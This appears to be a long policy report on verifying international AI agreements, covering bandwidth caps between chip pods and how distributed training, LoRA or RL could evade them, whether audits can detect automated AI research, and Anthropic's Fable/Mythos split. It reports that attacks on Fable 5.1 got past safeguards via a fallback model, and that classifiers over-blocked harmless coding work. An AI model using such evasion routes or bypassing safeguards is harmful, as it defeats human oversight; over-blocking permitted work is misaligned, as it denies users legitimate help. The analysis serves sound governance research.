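Training a model and running it use similar arithmetic but strain different parts of the hardware. A model writes its answer one token (a short piece of text) at a time. The chips have to read the model's weights from memory for each token, so memory speed often limits how fast they can answer. A company with many users runs many copies of the model, which do not need to communicate with one another.

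Developers also train many copies of the model at once, each on different data. At each step, every copy calculates a gradient, a set of corrections to the weights. The copies have to average their gradients before the next step, or they would become different models. A gradient contains one number for every weight, so it is about as large as the model.

Scher and Thiergart calculated how much this matters in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Their example was Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion weights that Meta trained on groups, or pods, of 128 chips. At two bytes per weight, each pod had to send and receive 810 gigabytes (GB) in every step, and a step took 6.2 seconds:

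810 GB ÷ 6.2 seconds ≈ 131 GB per second

A pod using the same model to read users' questions handles about 40,000 tokens a second, and 17 bits are enough to identify each token:

40,000 × 17 bits ÷ 8 ≈ 85 kilobytes (KB) per second

Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic between pods.

Someone trying to evade a limit could use distributed training, which means training on chips with slow connections. Each pod might train alone for 100 steps, then compress its results to a hundredth of their size before sharing them. That would reduce the traffic to about 13 megabytes (MB) per second, still 150 times what inference needs. Scher and Thiergart suggested a cap of 125 KB per second in each direction, which would leave room for inference but make this kind of training about 100 times slower.

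Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, compared the network traffic from training a model and from running one, using two linked computers with two Nvidia A100 chips each. Ordinary training sent 1 to 3 GB per second between the computers, while answering text questions sent about 10 KB. A distributed training method that shared results only every 500 steps cut total traffic from over 10,000 GB to about 100 GB, but each exchange still caused a spike of 150 to 200 MB per second, which set off their alarm. The test was small, and the monitoring software ran on the computers it was monitoring, so a dishonest operator could easily have falsified the readings.

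### Three ways to build the restriction

The simplest version uses existing chips, which owners would arrange in pods with fast links inside each pod and a deliberately slow connection to everything else. Inspectors would check the networking equipment, partly by camera, without seeing the code, the weights or users' messages.

In 2024, Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a chip design called "Fixed Set", which would let a chip communicate at full speed only with an authorised group of other chips. They were looking for technical features that could exempt chips from American export controls. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* makes a similar proposal that would give manufacturers time to comply, because some of the features need years of research.

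A third possibility is a chip that lacks the operations needed for training. Several designs already specialise in inference, including Groq's chips, Amazon's Inferentia and the Sohu. But a chip that is best at inference may still be able to train, and Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 blog post about training on Inferentia. Some designs lack operations needed for backpropagation, the backward pass through a model that produces the gradient, but a capable state could approximate those operations or do them on other chips. Scher and Thiergart warn that making inference chips useless for training "may prove extremely difficult or effectively impossible".

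Scher and Thiergart assume a political effort like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The table compares their ratings with those in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

| Restriction | Scher and Thiergart | *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttled links between pods | High feasibility, 1–2 years | Near-term | Owners can reverse it |
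| Fixed groups built into chips | Medium, 3–5 years | Speculative | Needs new chips |
| Inference-only chips | Medium, 1–4 years | Not rated | Owners may find ways to train on them |

### What the market and the export rules favour

Buyers have little reason to want a chip that can run AI models but not train them. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, reports that American AI companies cannot get enough chips, and that training, research and serving customers are all increasing demand. DeepSeek moves some of its chips to research at night, which an owner of inference-only chips could not do. Such chips would have to be cheaper or faster at inference to make up for this, or governments would have to reward buyers for choosing them.

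The United States has already tried a mild limit on the speed of links between chips. Its 2022 export rules covered chips that combined high processing speed with fast links, so Nvidia made the H800 for China, with slower links than its H100. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on about 2,000 H800s. In October 2023 the US government stopped using link speed as a test and restricted the H800. The H800's links still carried hundreds of gigabytes per second, so DeepSeek's training run is weak evidence against a limit a million times tighter.

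The Bureau of Industry and Security also asked for comments on limiting data transfer outside an authorised pod to 1 GB per second. By Scher and Thiergart's figures, distributed training needs only about 13 MB per second, so this limit would not have slowed it.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performed about a seventh as much arithmetic as the H100 but read its memory slightly faster, which suited it to inference. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20, or any chip with similar memory or link speeds, to China, because the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Officials were worried about what China could do by running models as well as by training them, and an exemption for inference chips would not address that. A few months later the government agreed to grant licences.

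### What ordinary users would lose

A cap of 125 KB per second would be unworkable if it always applied, because loading Llama 3.1 onto a pod would take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

Images are another difficulty because they contain more data than text. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, a few chips generating one image every two seconds peaked at about 700 KB per second. This was below the test's limit of 1 MB per second but nearly six times Scher and Thiergart's cap. A regulator would therefore have to set different limits for different services. Scientific simulations, such as weather forecasts, also need fast links between chips.

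Lucid Computing, a start-up that hopes to build such a system, proposes a looser bandwidth limit in its design brief *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*. Each pod of 72 chips would be allowed 125 MB per second, a thousand times Scher and Thiergart's cap. To make up for this, a router would send users' requests to pods at random, so that one pod could not reliably pass its work to another. Each pod would also have only enough memory to run a model the size of today's largest, while training a model ten times larger would need the memory of 36 to 71 pods.

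The main burden would fall on developers. A pod could only receive requests and return answers, so a computer outside the pod would have to run any web searches or programs the model needed. Fine-tuning and debugging would become much harder. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* describes similarly inflexible facilities, with fixed software and limited connections, that engineers could build now with proven technology. It recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects instead of general use.

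### Training that consists mostly of inference

Limits on the links between pods of chips target pretraining, in which pods constantly exchange gradients. Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference and needs fewer of these exchanges. If producing trial answers took nine tenths of the compute, restricted pods could do that part, and an unrestricted cluster a tenth of the size otherwise needed could update the weights.

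The cap would still interfere, because the pods need the updated weights before they can produce the next round of answers. If full-speed loading were possible only every 48 hours, the pods would often be using an old version of the model. A developer could avoid this by changing only a small part of the model, a technique called LoRA. If the changes came to a thousandth of Llama 3.1's size, about 0.8 GB, they would pass through the 125 KB-per-second cap in less than two hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list reinforcement learning and LoRA as possible ways around the limits but have not yet tested either.

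Restricted pods could also generate training data for a new model. At the speeds Scher and Thiergart use, a pod generates about 8,000 tokens a second, so a thousand pods could generate about 15 trillion tokens in three weeks. That is roughly as much text as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. The developer would still need unrestricted chips to train on the data, but might need fewer of them if the data were good.

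Small training runs would fit inside a single pod. If 128 chips each peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and average 35 per cent of that, they can complete 10²³ FLOP, the 2023 executive order's threshold for biological models, in about 26 days. The cap would not affect such a run, because the chips would not need to communicate outside the pod.

Inference itself can also be dangerous, since extra compute for each answer makes a model more capable and a thief can misuse a stolen model without training it further. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers an agreement that would also restrict research. Running a model takes relatively few chips, so if a model could do the forbidden research, monitors would need to check what people were asking it on almost every cluster, even those whose chips could only run models.

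### Is a long delay enough?

Defenders of these limits claim that they would slow training, not make it impossible. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that a cheat could train for longer, but argue that a well-set limit would make training about 100 times slower. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP that takes 100,000 chips 33 days would then take nine years. Lucid Computing estimates a slowdown of at least 350 times for a model ten times larger than today's largest. A three-month run on 32,000 chips would take almost 90 years, or would need about 11 million chips to finish in three months. An AI research tool produced that estimate, and nobody has yet tested the design against a determined cheat. The company says the protection is weaker for smaller models.

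The reply is persuasive when a state wants to overtake its rivals quickly, but weaker when it is willing to wait and catch up. From 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given ability halved an estimated every eight months. If that continues, better algorithms would cancel a hundredfold slowdown in about four and a half years.

Distributed training has also matured rapidly since 2023, according to *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026), which studies it as a way for Europe to combine its scattered data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. The machines training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, shared results only once every 38 minutes, while Scher and Thiergart allowed for an exchange about every ten minutes. INTELLECT-1 was about a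 fortieth of Llama 3.1's size, so its success does not show that the method would work at the frontier. But a regulator would have to keep tightening the cap as the methods improved, and could not lower it below what inference needs.

### Inference-only computing against the five tests

On the first test, whether the danger depends on the step, restricted chips would help limit the training of new frontier models but would not prevent the misuse of existing ones. They do well on the second test because most businesses only want answers from a model and would not notice a well-set limit on the links between chips. Businesses that fine-tune models, produce many images or run simulations would need access to unrestricted chips.

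Inspectors could also see throttled links fairly easily if the state let them in. Their chance of detecting misuse in time would depend on how quickly an owner could restore the fast links. Replacing cables and switches takes far less time than building a data centre, and afterwards the chips would be as good at training as before. Cameras would have to reveal the change within days, because a large training run can take only about a month. Permanent limits inside the chips would be harder to undo.

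Permanent limits, however, would apply only to new chips. Scher and Thiergart expect inference-only chips to take at least two years to develop and test, and manufacturers would then need time to mass-produce them. Governments would also have to track the millions of general-purpose chips already installed, or throttle their links, until those chips wore out or became obsolete, because anyone planning a forbidden training run could use them instead.

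## Can automated AI research be isolated from ordinary AI work?

Automated AI research means AI systems designing, coding, running and judging the experiments that improve AI. Chips that could run models but not train them would still let AI systems do this work, because a model runs inference whenever it writes code or plans an experiment. Some people regard automated AI research as the real counterpart of enrichment because it could quickly turn a modest lead into a large one. Hendrycks and colleagues treat it as a way for one state to get decisively ahead. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote that once AI systems help make smarter ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

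Suppose a laboratory is three months ahead of its nearest rival and then doubles its pace for a year, while the rival's pace stays the same. After that year, the laboratory is 15 months ahead, measured at the old pace. If its better models then speed up its research again, the lead grows even faster. Enrichment has no such feedback, because enriching uranium does not help anyone design better centrifuges.

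### What the work consists of

*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own practice in mid-2026, divides building a model into engineering and research. Engineers write the code and oversee the training, while researchers decide which experiments to run and interpret the results. In both kinds of work, a person now often gives a goal to an agent, a program that lets a model run commands and work through many steps by itself. The agent edits the code, launches an experiment on the company's cluster, reads the result and tries something else.

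Anthropic runs a small version of this loop with each new model. It gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so these figures do not mean that real training runs got 52 times faster.

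Anthropic has also tried a more open-ended project, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The method also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

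Humans still do most of the choosing of what to work on. Anthropic took 129 moments at which a researcher had gone off course and had models propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, rated the model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20 per cent of the time.

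Much automated AI research is hard to tell from ordinary software engineering. In one case, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours. In another, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced a type of error in the service Anthropic sells to customers. Both times, Claude read logs, changed code and tested it. Anthropic's staff use Claude Code, the same tool that customers use to write software, though sometimes with unreleased models.

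### How far automation has gone

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the American nonprofit METR, which tests AI models, argued that the increase still implies researchers got more than twice as much done. He assumed the new code was as good as the old, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

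More code does not necessarily mean faster progress, so METR looked at the models themselves in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

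The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR plotted each model's score and found that the slope was 1.9 times as steep after October 2025 as before. From this and other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times.

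The estimate depends on how METR did the analysis. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Adding other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic may also have progressed unusually slowly before late 2025, which would make the later speed-up look larger.

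METR then estimated how much of the speed-up came from AI. It confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause, and judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. Another possible explanation was a better training method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. METR subjectively estimated that AI help accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed on the share, and one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

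Outsiders cannot check that 80 per cent. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR reports that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could speed up other developers. METR could disclose that the redactions had happened and which conclusions depended on the redacted material. The published test scores are therefore weaker evidence than METR had, and readers have to decide how far to trust its judgement about the rest.

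### The thresholds that laboratories set themselves

Anthropic's safety policy has two ways to reach its threshold for automated research. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other requires that the pace of progress double, that AI plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of that increase, and that progress seem likely to accelerate even more if the trend continued. The table compares these criteria with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

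| Company | Faster research | Replacing researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI doubles the pace of progress, whether the company observes this or expects it | A model could stand in for all its research staff |
| OpenAI | Lower level: a model helps as much as giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer. Higher level: a generation of progress takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Higher level: an agent is a better research scientist than any human |
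| Google DeepMind | Using a model has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | A model could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |

The companies' definitions are based on the pace of progress or the ability of a model, and none identifies an activity that a monitor could look for in a data centre. They also leave a lot of room for argument. Twice the old pace would cross Anthropic's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's, which is five times the old pace.

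Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner (2026) notes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that a day earlier the company had published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. The two statements can both be true, because the policy covers the company's whole trajectory as well as single models. The filing does not identify the future models or give the size or date of the acceleration Anthropic expects.

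Anthropic's view had changed quickly. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but a private version said it was plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated that one of the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

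Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, disagreed and judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She is a METR researcher but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted assessment. If an inspector and the operator of an enrichment plant disagree about a uranium measurement, they can take another sample. Here, the people with the best access to the data still could not agree on whether the speed-up had passed a factor of 2.

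### Does compute set the limit?

AI researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a laboratory had a million automated researchers and no more chips than before, most of the researchers might spend their time waiting for experiments to finish. If compute limits automated research, then governments that count chips also limit that research. If it doesn't, a country with a good model and a modest number of chips might keep improving the model.

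Whitfill and Wu put the problem into an economic model. A laboratory's algorithms improve at the rate:

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is the compute available for experiments, and L is the combined research labour of humans and AI. θ sets the overall scale. If φ is below 1, each proportional improvement is harder to find than the last. λ is at most 1 and accounts for the effort wasted when many researchers work at once. F combines compute and labour into research effort, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one can replace the other.

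If σ is above 1, labour can make up for a shortage of compute, for example through better-designed experiments, and runaway progress occurs when φ + λ is more than 1. If σ is below 1, compute limits the research effort no matter how many AI researchers there are. Runaway progress would then require φ above 1, meaning that ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, since human researchers alone would already have been enough to cause runaway progress.

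The table shows how research effort depends on σ when labour grows and compute stays the same. It assumes that compute and labour start with equal weight.

| σ | Ten times the labour | A hundred times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the effort | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from wages, staff numbers and chip prices for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute got cheaper relative to staff, the companies used much more of it per employee, which gave a σ of 2.58. But an experiment might be useful only if it is close to the size of the latest models. Those models grew so fast that the price of each such experiment rose faster than wages. On this assumption, the estimate was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically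 indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The data cannot show which of the two estimates is right. There are 27 observations, one for each company in each year. The companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. The lower estimate depends on the number of large experiments a company could run, and this assumption holds that number constant. They warn that the lower estimate could be "badly wrong" for this reason.

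*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that limited compute would prevent a runaway based on software alone only if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and that nobody knows whether they must. It also cites estimates by Ho and Whitfill that each doubling of research effort has produced 1.2 to 1.9 doublings in AI software efficiency. Above 1, better software more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find, as long as compute does not limit progress.

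*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also considers human labour, inference compute, training compute and data as possible limits. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies when AI labour can replace human labour, but deliberately leaves out the possibility that experiments run short of compute, so its results cannot settle the dispute.

Anthropic's recent record is some evidence against a hard limit. Cotra works backwards from the doubled pace of progress, which comes partly from more training compute and partly from better algorithms. If each used to supply half, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double the total. If algorithms supplied two thirds, they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times. With σ at 1 and equal weights, labour has to increase by the square of the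 speed-up in algorithms, so this range requires four to nine times the labour. She raises this to roughly ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

No increase in labour could have produced that speed-up if σ were 0, and almost none could have if σ were 0.5. So if METR is right that AI help caused most of the acceleration, the lowest estimates of σ look wrong for now. But METR's conclusion rests on redacted evidence, and Anthropic's compute was still growing while its research sped up. Nobody has yet observed what automated researchers achieve when the supply of chips stops growing.

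*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) adds that Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind this finding. Human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. Its agents produce code faster than people can review it, so the company has had to use Claude as a reviewer as well.

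### What an outsider could observe

An outside auditor might start by estimating a laboratory's internal compute, subtracting the compute billed to customers from the total. The remainder would include safety tests, failed experiments, synthetic data generation and staff asking Claude to draft emails, and automated research may be only a small part of it. A thousand projects like the $18,000 one on weak supervisors would cost $18 million, less than half a per cent of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research compute in 2024. Experiments on full-sized models would be far easier to notice.

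Some of the inference might look like external use. A developer could sell access to an affiliated company whose agents did the research, and the developer's accounts would record the usage as ordinary sales. A start-up that rented the same model to improve its own AI would also be an ordinary customer.

Experiment logs would be much better evidence. They could record whether a person or an agent launched each run, what instructions the agent had, what it changed and whether the change helped. Anthropic's policy already calls for recording critical AI development work, and for using AI to search the records for security threats from staff and AI systems. But these logs would also list the methods that make the company's models better, so a rival with a copy could skip most of the experiments.

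Staffing is weaker evidence. A company that improves its models faster with the same number of researchers may be automating their work, but it may also have hired better people or bought more chips. Whitfill and Wu used commercial estimates of staff numbers that did not separate researchers from sales staff. Automation also leaves fewer employees who could report a violation.

Tracking a company's public releases would give a late and misleading picture of its progress. A model can help build its successor for months before the public learns that it exists. Mowshowitz points out that a sceptic looking only at public models could explain Anthropic's recent progress as a single jump. The faster trend became clear only once METR added unreleased models, dating each from when most employees could use it.

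### Could an audit replace a physical signature?

Enriched uranium leaves traces that a laboratory can measure, whereas automated AI research differs from ordinary AI work in its purpose and in how a company organises it. The chips do not change when an agent switches from fixing a customer's website to improving a training method. An auditor who can read instructions, compare documents and question staff is more likely than a sensor to detect the switch.

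METR's earlier work shows that such an audit can catch mistakes. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that in February 2026 Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its original review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence about the model, but judged Anthropic's case for it inadequate. It recommended a larger survey with more precise answer options, and earlier indicators of progress.

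Even better surveys would still measure opinions. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 Anthropic researchers was that AI made them about four times as productive. By October, the average answer in informal Slack polls was about 12 times. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Cotra's estimate of ten times the labour is close to the second figure, which is encouraging, but it rests on a chain of assumptions and is not a measurement.

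An audit's main weakness is that it depends on the company's cooperation. METR worked from the records and interviews that Anthropic provided, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself. Such an audit could miss a secret group of agents on a separate cluster, just as nuclear accounting misses an undeclared plant. Anthropic writes that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

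Evaluators who work permanently inside a laboratory would notice more than occasional visitors would. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, compares them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, observes that the company was willing to accept embedded evaluators on its own, but wanted other ways of slowing development to apply to the whole industry.

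Unlike a bank examiner, who has legal powers, METR was there by invitation. Rival governments would face a harder version of the problem. Anthropic let friendly evaluators from its own country see evidence that it withheld from the public because it might help other AI companies. It is hard to imagine an American laboratory showing the same records to a Chinese inspector, or a Chinese laboratory showing its records to an American one. Vaynman and Volpe describe this problem, in which the access needed to tell two uses apart is also the most damaging to grant.

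An embedded evaluator could still help verify a limited promise. A company might commit to keeping a person responsible for approving every large experiment, or to reporting when agents start choosing research directions themselves. The evaluator could check approvals against the logs and ask staff whether the approvers had actually reviewed the experiments. This would work best in a company that wanted to be believed, because one that wanted to cheat could comply with the letter of the rule by having a manager approve experiments in bulk without reviewing them.

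### Automated research against the five tests

The first test is whether the danger depends on the step. Automated research does well on this test for only one danger, a sudden and lasting lead over rivals. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much by hiring any number of people, so such a lead might depend on automation. But human researchers could also build a model that helps someone make a pathogen or attack a power grid, though they would take longer.

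Most civilian users only want the finished model, so they can do without a laboratory's automated research, just as they can do without a training run. They would lose much more if a rule covered coding agents. The laboratories would also resist a restriction more strongly than power companies resist buying foreign fuel. As Mowshowitz reads the filing for Anthropic's share sale, the company makes AI that builds AI the core of its business plan and warns that it would lose to its rivals without such AI.

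Automated AI research is harder for outsiders to observe than any step in the nuclear fuel cycle. They can see the building and perhaps recognise some of the training, but they cannot see whether people or AI systems are choosing the experiments. For that, they would have to rely on logs, interviews and evaluators inside the company.

Even the laboratory can struggle to detect acceleration in time. Anthropic has admitted to investors that it failed to identify a past acceleration until after it had happened. METR published its review 16 weeks after the date of the models it covered. A laboratory working at twice its old pace would make more than seven months of ordinary progress in those 16 weeks. Anthropic tries to address this by counting expected as well as observed acceleration in its policy, but outsiders cannot see the forecasts. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, puts the chance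 that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60 per cent, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The fifth test is whether these answers hold as the technology improves, and the definition of automated AI research keeps changing. At the start of 2025, a rule on laboratories where AI wrote most of the code would have singled out something exceptional, but by May 2026 it would have covered ordinary work at Anthropic.

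## Are dangerous AI systems and commercial models different things?

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are one model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, but organisations have to apply to Anthropic for Mythos, because it will do more of the biology and hacking work that could hurt people. The finished model is the last candidate for a separable step, and this arrangement tests it. If dangerous and commercial models were different things, governments could forbid or guard the dangerous ones and leave the rest of the market alone.

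On the continuum view, danger is a by-product of general ability, so the best assistant for programmers or biologists is also the most dangerous model. On the distinct-artefact view, engineers can define dangerous systems well enough to avoid building them, while still building nearly everything customers want.

### The continuum view

A programmer repairing a security flaw and an attacker exploiting it both have to find it first. A biologist planning a vaccine and someone planning to spread a virus both need to know how the virus infects people. All of these tasks draw on the same general abilities, such as reading technical papers, noticing mistakes and persisting with a long plan. A developer who improves any of these abilities improves the model for everyone who uses it.

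The way Anthropic tests for danger supports this view. A model reaches its higher threshold for biology and chemistry if it could stand in for rare experts, because a shortage of experts holds back people who want to develop new weapons. To see how close Mythos 5.2 was, Anthropic gave small teams research tasks and let them use the model. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. One task concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare earths. On the first, 13 of 16 people said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 on the second. Graders estimated that the work would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

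No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold, and Mowshowitz agreed. But a drug company would value a model that saved its scientists three weeks, so this kind of test measures usefulness and danger together.

The AI Frontiers contributors go further and argue that AI is only one of several things that make it easier for a country to build weapons of mass destruction. Having more people with physics doctorates is another, and governments do not regulate advanced degrees like weapons. The comparison works well for states, which can hire physicists anyway. It is weaker for a lone attacker, who could never hire a hundred physicists but might be able to run a hundred copies of a model.

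### The distinct-artefact view

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, argues in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that the danger comes from combining three properties. Autonomy is the ability to act without supervision, generality is the range of tasks a system can do, and intelligence is skill at difficult tasks. A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is very skilled but narrow, and it does not act on its own. The first version of ChatGPT was broad but could not act for long on its own.

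Aguirre thinks people can get most of what they want from AI systems that have only one or two of these properties. He proposes stricter rules for systems that combine more of them, and a ban on any system trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP or running at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second, until governments agree to lift it. The second limit is the combined peak speed of 100,000 Nvidia H800 chips.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose building AI that does not pursue goals. One part of their "Scientist AI" would build theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. It could tell a chemist how likely a compound was to work, but it would not set out to make one. It could also estimate the chance that an action proposed by another AI system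 would cause harm, so that the operator could block it.

The *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), which Aguirre's institute organised and Bengio signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It does not call for restrictions on the chatbots and coding tools of the time.

These proposals rest on the claim that one danger, a system nobody can control, comes from a kind of system that few customers need. This does not require useful AI to be harmless, since people already live with dangerous cars and chemicals.

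Customers have since started paying for that kind of system. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI advertises a long run in which its model Kimi K3.1 Pro built a simulator of human walking, then tested and improved it over 167 rounds. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists three working electronic devices that the model designed from scratch and a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that took it 30 hours. These models are broad and skilled, and they work for long periods with little supervision, so they come close to Aguirre's combination.

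Bengio's proposed Scientist AI has a different difficulty, because whether a system acts depends partly on the software around the model. A short program could repeatedly ask a question-answering system which step would most probably achieve a goal and carry out the answer. A Scientist AI would therefore stay passive only while its owner wanted it to. It would also answer a poisoner's chemistry questions as accurately as a pharmacist's unless someone screened them.

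### One model under two names

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations with "identical model weights". Anthropic calls the 5.2 versions "the same underlying model", and Mowshowitz, who read their system card, reports that they differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos.

| | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
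| Weights | Same | Same |
| Training | Same | Same |
| Safeguards | Strong blocks on biology and hacking | Looser in both fields |
| Access | Anyone | Organisations that Anthropic has approved for medical or security work |

The safeguards include classifiers, separate programs that check each exchange and step in when it looks like dangerous work. An older, weaker model may then take over the task, according to the blogger paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026). Paddo reports that in Anthropic's attack tests on Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on this substitute, so the attackers got past the safeguards without help from the strongest model.

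The screening can hinder ordinary users. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of coding agents, because the classifiers intervened on tasks unrelated to hacking. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers will keep blocking some harmless work, and says it chose a wide safety margin because the model had become better at hacking. If dangerous requests looked very different from commercial ones, the classifiers would make this mistake less often. Still, a five-point drop is modest for a version that Anthropic can offer to everybody.

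Ordinary companies also get some of the restricted version's stronger hacking ability, but only for one task. Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.1 and is available to all of Anthropic's enterprise customers, scans code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review.

This case is evidence against the idea that dangerous and commercial models are different artefacts, since Anthropic had to build the dangerous one to sell the other. It better supports the idea that a company can sell a safer service from a dangerous model. That separation depends on Anthropic keeping control of the weights, just as keeping reactor fuel separate from bomb material depends on somebody guarding the centrifuges.

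### Taking the hacking out of Kimi

Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its models, so it cannot keep a classifier between its users and the model. To withhold an ability, it has to leave that ability out of the weights. It tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as the company's earlier model, K3, with much more post-training.

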